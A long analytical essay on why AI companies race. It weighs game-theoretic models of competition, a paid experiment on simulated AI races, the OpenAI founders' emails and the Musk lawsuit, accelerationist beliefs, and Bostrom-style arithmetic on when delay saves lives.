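Gan never measures the contest, but treats it as a residual. Gan assumes that labs put 50% of their computing power into research. At that speed, another month of delay would remove 8.3% of hazard, and discounting and the hazard externality explain why a lab would pass up 0.75%. Gan then sets κ so that the contest accounts for the other 7.5%, but anything else that makes a company's leaders want speed could also explain it.

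A founder's private benefit fits easily into the model, because the algebra is the same whoever values the prize. Gan points out that the assumed speed determines only κ multiplied by π, so it can't separate how decisive a head start is from how much winning is worth. In the main calibration, the prize is worth three times the rest of a lab's value. If only a third of that prize is commercial and the rest is the founder's private benefit, removing the private benefit gives a case Gan has already calculated, with a smaller prize and the same κ. Research falls from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. By the same formula as before, takeoff would last about 29 months instead of 18, so the founder's ambition would account for an 11-month difference that the paper would have attributed to competition.

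Impatience can also produce this speed, even without a prize for winning. If the contest is removed and the discount rate rises from 3% to 33% a year, the equation again gives a research share of 50%. Investors who demanded returns of 33% a year could lead to that rate, as could a founder who measures each month's delay in patients AI would have cured. A common rule removes the reward for beating a rival but doesn't make anyone more patient. If labs this impatient chose the rule together, they would set the research share at 3.1%, which leaves a 33% chance of catastrophe instead of 6%. A government that wanted less risk would have to overrule them.

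How much the contest explains also depends on how dangerous leaders think full speed is. If they put the risk below about 12%, the contest isn't needed, because discounting and the hazard externality already push labs past 50% research. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates aren't specifically about a rapid takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but they are low enough to raise doubt that the residual must be large.

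One founder with an unusually strong wish to win may even be enough to create the competitive pressure that speeds up all the others. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models competitors who each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology, when the loosest restrictions determine the danger for all of them. A company with tighter restrictions than its rival lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens them until they match. Whether the competitors can sustain a given level of restraint depends only on the one who values winning most.

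To separate these explanations, we would need to measure how many customers a company gains when its model takes the lead, how long they stay, and how much the company's market value rises. Those measurements would give estimates of κ and the commercial prize. If the two together supplied only 2% of the 7.5%, other causes would have to supply the rest. We would also need each lab's actual division of computing power over time, to replace the assumed 50%, and its leaders' private estimates of the danger. Even then, we could distinguish a founder's impatience from an investor's only by finding cases where one of them changed and the other didn't.

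The paper acknowledges much of this in its section on limits. Its targets are illustrative, so it identifies no causal effect from observed behaviour, and its checks don't prove that the equilibria it reports are the only ones. In the model, computing power grows by itself, safety learning doesn't increase with computing power, and customer revenue doesn't enter the labs' payoffs. The fitting also fails if takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no value of κ then makes labs settle on 50% research.

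Labs also can't respond to each other if they choose one research share for the whole period. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, lets two firms change speed whenever they like, including pausing and restarting, which firms in *Racing to Ruin* couldn't do. Firms that are level can then both pause, provided they haven't gone too far beyond what safety research can handle. If real companies can restrain each other this way, they need a common rule less than Gan's numbers suggest. But racing can still be an equilibrium for both firms even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can.

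### Whether more companies means more racing

Economists at the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University instead measure competition by the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper that Gan cites, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety takes longer but makes a disaster less likely. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its own to speed. The industry then moves faster, and what it builds is more likely to cause a disaster.

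There is also a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though they expect success in building artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain from building it. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by another method and calls the conditions in which firms race despite expecting harm the "suicide region".

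As in *Racing to Ruin*, then, executives could believe their own warnings, care only about profit and still build AI. According to Bueno de Mesquita, firms may support industry-wide rules because they reduce the pressure to give up safety. That may not be why Altman or Amodei asked for rules, since a founder with other motives could ask for them too.

This model gives more reason than Gan's to hope that one company acting alone can slow the race. If a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and under the main calibration a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' speed.

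Adding firms doesn't always make things worse. In the main version of Gan's model, it does. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50%, and four or five put in 95%, the most the model allows. But if each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, instead of a share of a fixed total, competitive pressure peaks at three labs. In the earlier solo paper, Polborn found that two competitors can be the worst number, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins as the number of competitors grows. By that paper's formula, two are worse than three whenever the keenest competitor would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning.

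These results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether companies share a fixed pool of resources and whether the danger comes from all of them or only the most reckless. Nobody has measured which assumptions fit the AI industry. So if the race sped up as more companies joined, that would be weaker evidence for the structural account than it seems.

### Paying people to race

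None of these models is based on observations of actual racing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI, and competition between developers or states was among the five rated most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But the survey measures experts' beliefs about racing, which may partly come from the models, since many of the experts have presumably read them.

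*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports how people behaved in a simulated AI race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other person. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game.

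The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and in a tie they shared it. Each round also paid a small sum. Players got 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Only a player who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

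In a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe would expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. So only the two riskier versions contain a trap, because in the 10% version the players do slightly better if both race.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected a maximum risk of 90% to make people more careful than one of 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict who played Unsafe, but it didn't. The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference (about a third of a standard deviation) that was only just statistically significant.

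The paper emphasises findings from analyses the researchers did after seeing these results. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. In one regression, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This resembles the matching behaviour of a stag hunt, but some of the effect may come from chance pairings of two reckless people, who would seem to copy each other even if they weren't. In another regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others overall, the effect is weaker and narrowly misses statistical significance.

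Despite the paper's title, falling behind is a rather weak predictor of Unsafe choices. In the simplest analysis that includes position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly *more* often, though this could be chance. One reason may be that choosing Unsafe helps players get ahead, so habitual risk-takers are often in front. The title's claim is supported only in a more complicated analysis, where the effect of position can depend on what both players have just done. If both had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those in front were more likely to choose Unsafe.

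The participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, even where both players stood to lose by it. They did so although they weren't trying to make history or hasten a utopia and had no lenders to repay. That supports the structural claim about AI companies, that ordinary people with ordinary incentives will race.

The experiment doesn't show how much the rivalry contributed to players' choices. Every participant had an opponent, so we can't compare their choices with those of someone developing alone. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 units more per round whatever the other player did, which was a reason to choose it apart from the rivalry. And the setback fell only on the player who took the risk, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality, which is half of Gan's explanation.

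The result about risk preference doesn't show that personality is irrelevant in a race, so it doesn't count against the ambition account. The test measured how people choose between gambles worth at most £1.40, which isn't the same as wanting to control the most powerful technology in the world. The study also sampled the public, whereas founders have had to start a company and beat others to money and staff. If founders are unusual because of what it takes to become one, this sample can't reveal it.

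Different players can behave differently under the same rules. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same game and found that they used more extreme strategies than people did. Language models aren't founders either, but the comparison suggests a better experiment, in which some participants could receive a secret bonus for finishing first, as a stand-in for a founder's private benefit, and others could play without a rival.

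## Founders' ambition

According to the ambition account, a founder gets something from winning that he wouldn't get from a rival's safe success. Suppose a competitor built powerful AI, it worked as intended and everyone shared the benefits. A founder who cared only about the outcome would be as pleased as if he had built it himself, but an ambitious one would feel that he had lost. This disappointment is part of what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

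Founders can want several things from winning, and it takes different things to satisfy them:

| What the founder wants | When a rival's safe success would satisfy him |
|---|---|
| Wealth | If he owned enough of the rival |
| Fame | If he got much of the credit |
| Power | If he had a say in how the rival used the AI |
| Victory over a particular person | If anyone but that person won |
| AI in the safest hands, which he thinks are his | If he came to trust the rival |

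Wealth is the least distinctive of these motives, because people with no wish to make history also want the company to make money. Coming second in a huge market can also be very profitable, whereas fame depends on being first. But a founder who wants fame could accept a rule that slowed every company equally, since one of them would still be first.

The wish to put AI in the safest hands is an altruistic form of ambition. A founder with this wish may want nothing for himself and still be unwilling to let anyone else build the technology. Suppose he thinks that his rivals' AI would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster and that his own would have a 10% chance. If he has a one-in-five chance of winning, joining the race lowers the overall risk from 20% to 18%. But another competitor also makes everyone hurry, which adds risk. In general, suppose he wins with probability q, his risk is a,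 his rivals' is r, and his entry adds d to the risk whoever wins. Joining then makes the world safer only if d is less than q(r − a).

Suppose one company is already at work, and four founders do this calculation in turn, each convinced that his own company would carry a 10% risk and the others 20%. Each entry adds one point of risk, and each founder expects the same chance of winning as everyone else. All four join, because even the last, with a one-in-five chance of winning, expects to remove two points of risk and add only one. If the five companies are actually equally dangerous, the risk has risen from 20% to 24%, even though nobody was selfish.

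### The struggle to control OpenAI

The best evidence of founders' motives is what they wrote to each other before they went to court. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of these messages public, and OpenAI published others in its defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets, but the record is partial because each side had reason to pick messages that helped its case.

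On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2014, Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI lab. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit.

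Altman didn't write that he had to be the one to build the technology. But a month later he suggested that he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz should decide how to use it wherever the good of the world didn't make the choice obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Neither man had an AI lab that could lose customers to Google, so the need to stay in business doesn't explain why they started one. They did so partly because they believed nobody could stop AI, and partly because they were confident that people like them should be in charge.

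Competition affected OpenAI almost immediately. On the day of the announcement in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to his staff. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016, Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of suspicion about a rival's character keeps the race going.

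Musk testified in 2026 that the idea for OpenAI followed a heated argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him "a speciesist for being pro-human", according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*. He was recalling the quarrel years later, in a case he hoped to win, but the emails show that he already feared DeepMind in 2016, long before the lawsuit.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's researchers had concluded that they needed far more computing power. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. Donations were unlikely to cover the cost for long, so the founders started planning a for-profit company and had to decide who would control it. In a timeline of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) claims that Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

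Musk's email of 13 September partly confirms this. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". His side would appoint four directors and the other founders three, but he wanted the board to grow to twelve or even sixteen, and on a board of sixteen his four seats would give him 25% of the votes. According to AP's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI’s beginnings* (2026), he said again at the trial that his majority would have shrunk as the company grew, while OpenAI claimed it had no assurance he would ever give it up.

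The voting rules Musk proposed help to explain the other founders' worry. A new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked new directors, keeping the board at seven and preserving his majority. The other founders could have blocked new directors too, but they had less reason to. This doesn't prove that Musk planned to keep control, but he would have lost it only if he still wanted to give it up.

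On 20 September, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AI, but the negotiation had shown that absolute control was "extremely important" to him. They said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can), so they thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself.

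They then asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years influence their own decisions. Nine minutes after the email arrived, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

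This email is strong evidence for the ambition account because Sutskever and Brockman were writing privately to Musk and Altman, at some risk to themselves, and also admitted their own motives. Between them, the four founders seem to have cared about power, titles, money and beating Hassabis, while also worrying about safety. But Sutskever and Brockman were in the middle of a negotiation, and they were guessing about what Musk and Altman wanted.

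Musk wasn't the only one who wanted control. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private journal that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI published these passages in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to give the context of extracts in Musk's court filing. In the same post, OpenAI alleges that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. Brockman repeated the Mars story under oath, according to the commentary *A Billion-Dollar Myth*. These claims come from Musk's opponents, so they deserve less weight than his own emails.

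Musk left the board in February 2018. *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer suggested he quit because the others wouldn't let him take control, while Musk said he wanted to concentrate on his other companies. His emails from the time suggest another reason: he expected OpenAI to lose. On 31 January he called it "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and the next day he argued that only Tesla, his car company, could pay for a serious attempt. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at "0%. Not 1%" unless its resources and execution changed dramatically.

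In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is almost the opposite of ambition, and a founder who gained nothing personally from winning could make it sincerely. But OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned, and founders who believe they are the safest people to build AGI won't find many rivals that qualify.

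### What the lawsuit settled

Musk sued in 2024 and later dropped his fraud claims, leaving only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment for trial, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

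The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, because the verdict form told jurors to skip that question once they found that the claims were late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Musk says he will appeal, and he asked for a separate final judgment so that he could do so at once. As of Mondaq's account, which covers events up to August 2026, the judge hadn't ruled on that request and Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still going ahead, alongside court-ordered mediation. The judge had expressed doubts about Musk's remaining claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI.

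The outcome doesn't prove either side's account of motives. But Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that the judge, in an earlier ruling, noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. That makes it hard to believe that he objected to profit itself.

### From the pause letter to xAI

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada about two weeks earlier. The company publicly announced its launch in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Delouya and colleagues reported that, at the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether he had disclosed his new company when he signed the letter.

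Neither Musk's signature on the pause letter nor his founding of xAI is good evidence of whether he sincerely wanted a pause. The obvious reading is that he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up, but he may also have preferred a pause for everyone and decided to race if there wasn't one, as a worried player does in a stag hunt. By xAI's own account, the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so he hadn't broken the letter's terms. But a pause at GPT-4's level wouldn't have held back a company with no model, and it would have given that company time to catch up.

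It is clearer that competition didn't force Musk to enter, because in early 2023 he had no frontier lab and so no AI customers to lose. That April, he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build an AI devoted to understanding the universe. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because humans are an interesting part of the universe. At the trial he said, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Both remarks are consistent with him believing that AI is safest under his control.

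Someone who simply wanted power might well express the same concern about AI's dangers, so the arrangements Musk was prepared to accept are more informative. In 2017 he wanted a majority of OpenAI, in 2018 he wanted Tesla to be its main source of money, in 2023 he founded his own company, and in 2025 he led a group that tried to buy OpenAI. Each time, his answer to the danger was one that gave him more control. There is some evidence on the other side, since he asked in his lawsuit for up to $134 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit and not to him, though winning would also have crippled a competitor of xAI.

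### Why DeepMind and Anthropic began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when hardly any other company was trying to build AGI. Hassabis said the plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which sounds more like scientific ambition and hope for a better world than a wish to beat anybody. Legg was also worried about AI, and in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong he called it his number one risk for the century. The emails from OpenAI's founders show that they feared what Hassabis might do with AGI, but give no evidence that he wanted to be a dictator.

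Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published by Anthropic in March 2023, argued that much safety research requires access to the most capable models, so somebody who cares about safety has to build them. It also reported that Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, and had kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. People who mainly wanted to be first would probably have released Claude, so the decision is evidence against fame as the founders' motive, though not against the conviction that they were the safest people to build AI.

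Anthropic's explanation is self-serving, as any company's account of its own founding is likely to be. But even if all these founders were sincere, the result looks like the example of the four who each thought they would make the race safer. At each step, people worried about the existing labs created another competitor. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google, several of OpenAI's senior people left to build AI more safely at Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI.

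### Whether one leader makes a difference

Even if founders have these motives, their companies might behave the same way under anybody else. A leader's effect is hard to measure because leaders often change when circumstances do. In their 2005 paper *Do Leaders Matter?*, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken got around this by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths should have nothing to do with the economy. They checked whether economic growth changed more from the years before each death to the years after it than it usually does between such periods.

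"Do Leaders Matter?", a 2005 paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, found that countries' economic growth changed after their leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents. It estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is a large effect. The effect came from autocracies, especially those without political parties or a legislature, and the paper found no clear effect in democracies.

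A founder with voting control is more like an autocrat than an elected president, so this result suggests that individuals matter more at founder-controlled companies. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because a country's growth is very different from the speed of a lab. The study also compares leaders of countries that already existed, so it can't show the effect of a founder creating a new competitor.

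In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed just over 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American firms, to see whether they took their habits with them. They first modelled firms' decisions and performance using the firm, the year and other characteristics, then added each manager's identity. This raised the share of variation explained from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, from 72% to 77% for return on assets, and only from 39% to 41% for debt. Managers therefore seem to have personal styles, which matter much more for some decisions than for others.

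This is weaker evidence than the deaths, because boards choose whom to hire. A board that has decided to buy other companies may look for a chief executive who likes acquisitions, in which case the board's plan explains both the appointment and the purchases. In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied chief executives who left for reasons such as death or illness, and found that firms' policies didn't change unusually much afterwards. That supports the structural account for ordinary managers, but founders may be different, since no board picked Musk to run xAI.

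### Whether someone else would have done it

Defenders of the structural account can reasonably reply that building advanced AI attracts ambitious people and that competition rewards the ones who push hardest. If Altman and Musk had stayed out, others like them would have founded similar companies and the race would still have happened, so their personalities explain only who is leading it.

How good this reply is depends on how many people could have taken the founders' place. Suppose N people could found a frontier lab, and their ambition is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the most ambitious one drops out, the highest remaining ambition is lower by 1/(N + 1) on average. With a hundred candidates the drop is about 0.01, so the individual hardly matters, but with five it is about 0.17. The drop could be larger if a few people are far more ambitious than everyone else, which seems plausible.

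The record suggests that OpenAI's founders were hard to replace at first. Brockman's notes, which OpenAI published, record Musk complaining that he had provided 70% of the cash while others named on the website had given nothing. It isn't obvious who would have paid if he hadn't. But by January 2018 Brockman was reporting very strong interest from investors, and Microsoft put in $1 billion the following year. Without Musk, something like OpenAI might have appeared a few years later. The cost of starting a frontier lab has since risen from tens of millions of dollars to billions, so probably fewer people could now start one from nothing.

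Two models weaken another answer, which is that in a field of five or six companies, one extra entrant matters even if somebody else would have come along eventually. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a third team can add 17 percentage points to the chance of disaster, but under the same assumptions a sixth adds only three. In the main version of Gan's model, a fifth lab doesn't speed up the other four at all.

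An entrant's character may matter more than the number of competitors, since in Polborn's model one unusually ambitious founder can speed up even a crowded field. By this reasoning, OpenAI probably did more to start a race in 2015, when DeepMind had few serious rivals, than xAI did in 2023. xAI could have made the race much worse only if Musk wanted to win more than Altman, Hassabis or Amodei did, and none of the emails shows that.

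## Accelerationist and utopian beliefs

On the belief account, convictions about the good AI will do produce the race. A founder who thinks AI will cure cancer, for example, could push his company as hard as he can because he wants the cure this decade, even if he would be just as pleased to see a rival build the safe AI that finds it.

Five convictions turn up repeatedly in what AI leaders and their backers write, and they raise speed in different ways.

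| Belief | Why it favours speed | Does it work without rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration is good in itself | Faster is better, almost whatever the technology does | Yes |
| Delay costs lives and abundance | People die every day of things AI might cure | Yes |
| AI may rightly succeed humanity | Losing control to AI is no great loss, so caution gains little | Yes |
| Advanced AI is inevitable | Holding back changes only who builds it | No |
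| A worse actor will win otherwise | Holding back gives the technology to someone dangerous | No |

A company with no competitors couldn't call its product inevitable, since it could decide not to build it. The belief that AI is inevitable, or that someone worse would otherwise build it, therefore makes competition more intense but can't drive a race on its own.

### Reasons to hurry without a rival

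In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked at Google X and later launched a computing start-up.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon, writing as beff, starts from physics. He argues that matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder), and that arrangements that do this well become more common. In his account, life is one such arrangement, intelligence helps life find more energy, and capitalism directs resources to whoever uses them best. He concludes that we should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

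The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the physics is right, because a tendency in nature needn't be good. One reader replied with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. Verdon also argues, more conventionally, that nobody understands an economy well enough to steer it from the top, so many competing experiments will discover more than a regulator can. This is a fair point about technologies whose failures we can survive and learn from, but it is much less reassuring about a technology that might kill everybody the first time it fails.

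In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen endorsed accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" (quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project). His list of enemies included "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. He also wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that preventing AI that would have saved people "is a form of murder" (quoted in Jones (2023), *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*).

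The heads of the frontier labs rarely praise speed for its own sake. Altman perhaps comes closest, but in a November 2026 post reported by NDTV Profit, he asked for limits on superintelligence and wrote, "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more". Pure accelerationism probably has little direct influence on what the labs do, though it may affect them through investors and politicians.

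The belief that people will die if AI is delayed is much more common. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks that major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, which come about once a year, drive over half of all progress in biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a lack of cleverness often holds back discovery, and guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that it could do 100 years' work in one, because experiments take time. His predictions include the end of most cancer and a lifespan of about 150 years, which might keep many people alive until medicine could extend their lives again.

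Yet Amodei doesn't use this to argue for haste. He says in the same essay that he usually talks about the risks because market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, while people can still do a lot to reduce the risks. His reasoning implies that someone who wants the cures should work on safety.

The strangest of the five beliefs is that people should accept AI as their successor. Verdon writes that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", that people should prepare for AI to take over from them and not resist it. Larry Page held a similar view, if Musk's account of their quarrel is accurate. Someone who believes this won't slow down much to keep humans in control, but should still care what kind of AI takes over, because one with no feelings or experiences would be a poor successor. Verdon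 answers that evolution would favour conscious minds over "zombie" ones, but he gives no evidence.

### Whether utopia calls for haste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for many believers in utopia, the better the future AI could bring, the less they should hurry to reach it. Yet his figures look like an overwhelming argument for speed. If our galactic supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling it loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives.

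Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying a utopian future by decades loses almost none of it, while extinction loses all of it. If that future would last a billion years, adding one percentage point of extinction risk loses as much of it in expectation as a delay of 10 million years. A bigger utopia doesn't help the case for speed, because it also makes extinction worse. Someone who values future people as much as present people should therefore put safety far above speed.

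Bostrom added that people who care only about those already alive face a harder choice, since fast progress might save them from dying of old age. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) analyzes that case, comparing humanity to a patient with heart disease who will die fairly soon without risky surgery, but who could either die during the operation or live for many years after it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

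That figure depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add and how those years are valued. If it added only 20 years, the same formula would give 33%. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, so that 1,400 years was worth about six times as much as 40, the threshold would be 83%. The formula also compares launching now with never launching, a choice hardly anyone faces. In practice the alternative is to launch later, when safety research has made some progress.

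The arithmetic of waiting is simple for someone who counts only living people and expects safe AI to end death. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. There are about 8.2 billion people, so that is 0.76% of them. Let p₀ be the chance that launching now kills everyone, and p₁ the chance if we wait a year. A person alive today reaches the age without death with probability 1 − p₀ if we launch now, and (1 − 0.0076)(1 − p₁) if we wait. Waiting is better if

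p₀ − p₁ > 0.0076 × (1 − p₁)

So a year's delay saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. The exact threshold is a little lower (about 0.6 points if the remaining risk is 20%), because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the disaster anyway.

If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, it is worth waiting until it reaches m/(k + m), where m is the death rate and k is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. This gives the following waits:

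| How much of the remaining risk each year removes | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 10 years |
| 20% | 2 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 2 years |

Bostrom found the same pattern, with the longest waits when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If it is hopelessly slow, waiting gains nothing, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Most of the waits he calculates are shorter than ten years, perhaps partly because his formula represents 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, over three times the actual share of people who die annually. Using 2.5% in the calculation above shortens the ten-year wait to five months.

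The sum leaves a lot out:

- It assumes that safe AI certainly ends death. This matters less than one might expect. If the chance were only one in ten, the threshold would fall from 0.76 to about 0.6 points, because extinction would then take less away from people too.
- It assumes that the cures come at once and reach everybody. If they came five to ten years after the AI, a year's delay would still cost about a year's deaths, only later ones.
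- It ignores other disasters that AI might prevent, a cost of delay that McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, emphasises. If these had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, the threshold would rise to about 0.86 points. For someone who counts all future people, it would be only about 0.1.
- It averages over ages. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in a year, so a selfish one should be much more patient than a selfish 80-year-old.

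The calculation also concerns delaying AI for the whole world, which no single company can do. Suppose a competent rival is three months behind. If the leading company stops, the cures come three months later, and about 0.19% of the people now alive die in the meantime. Racing to stay ahead is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.19 percentage points to the risk. So a founder who wanted only the cures would have little reason to try to stay ahead, unless his own speed made everyone else faster.

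In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that for many of the settings he considers, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. But a company in a close race can't pause without risking being overtaken. Bostrom also wrote, in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he endorses overall. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls its accelerationism abhorrent.

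The argument soon reached Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), who presented it in February in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, though that doesn't show that Anthropic acts on it. The arithmetic shows that hope for a utopia isn't enough to justify haste. A believer also has to think that the danger is small, or that waiting won't reduce it much.

### The ideological critique

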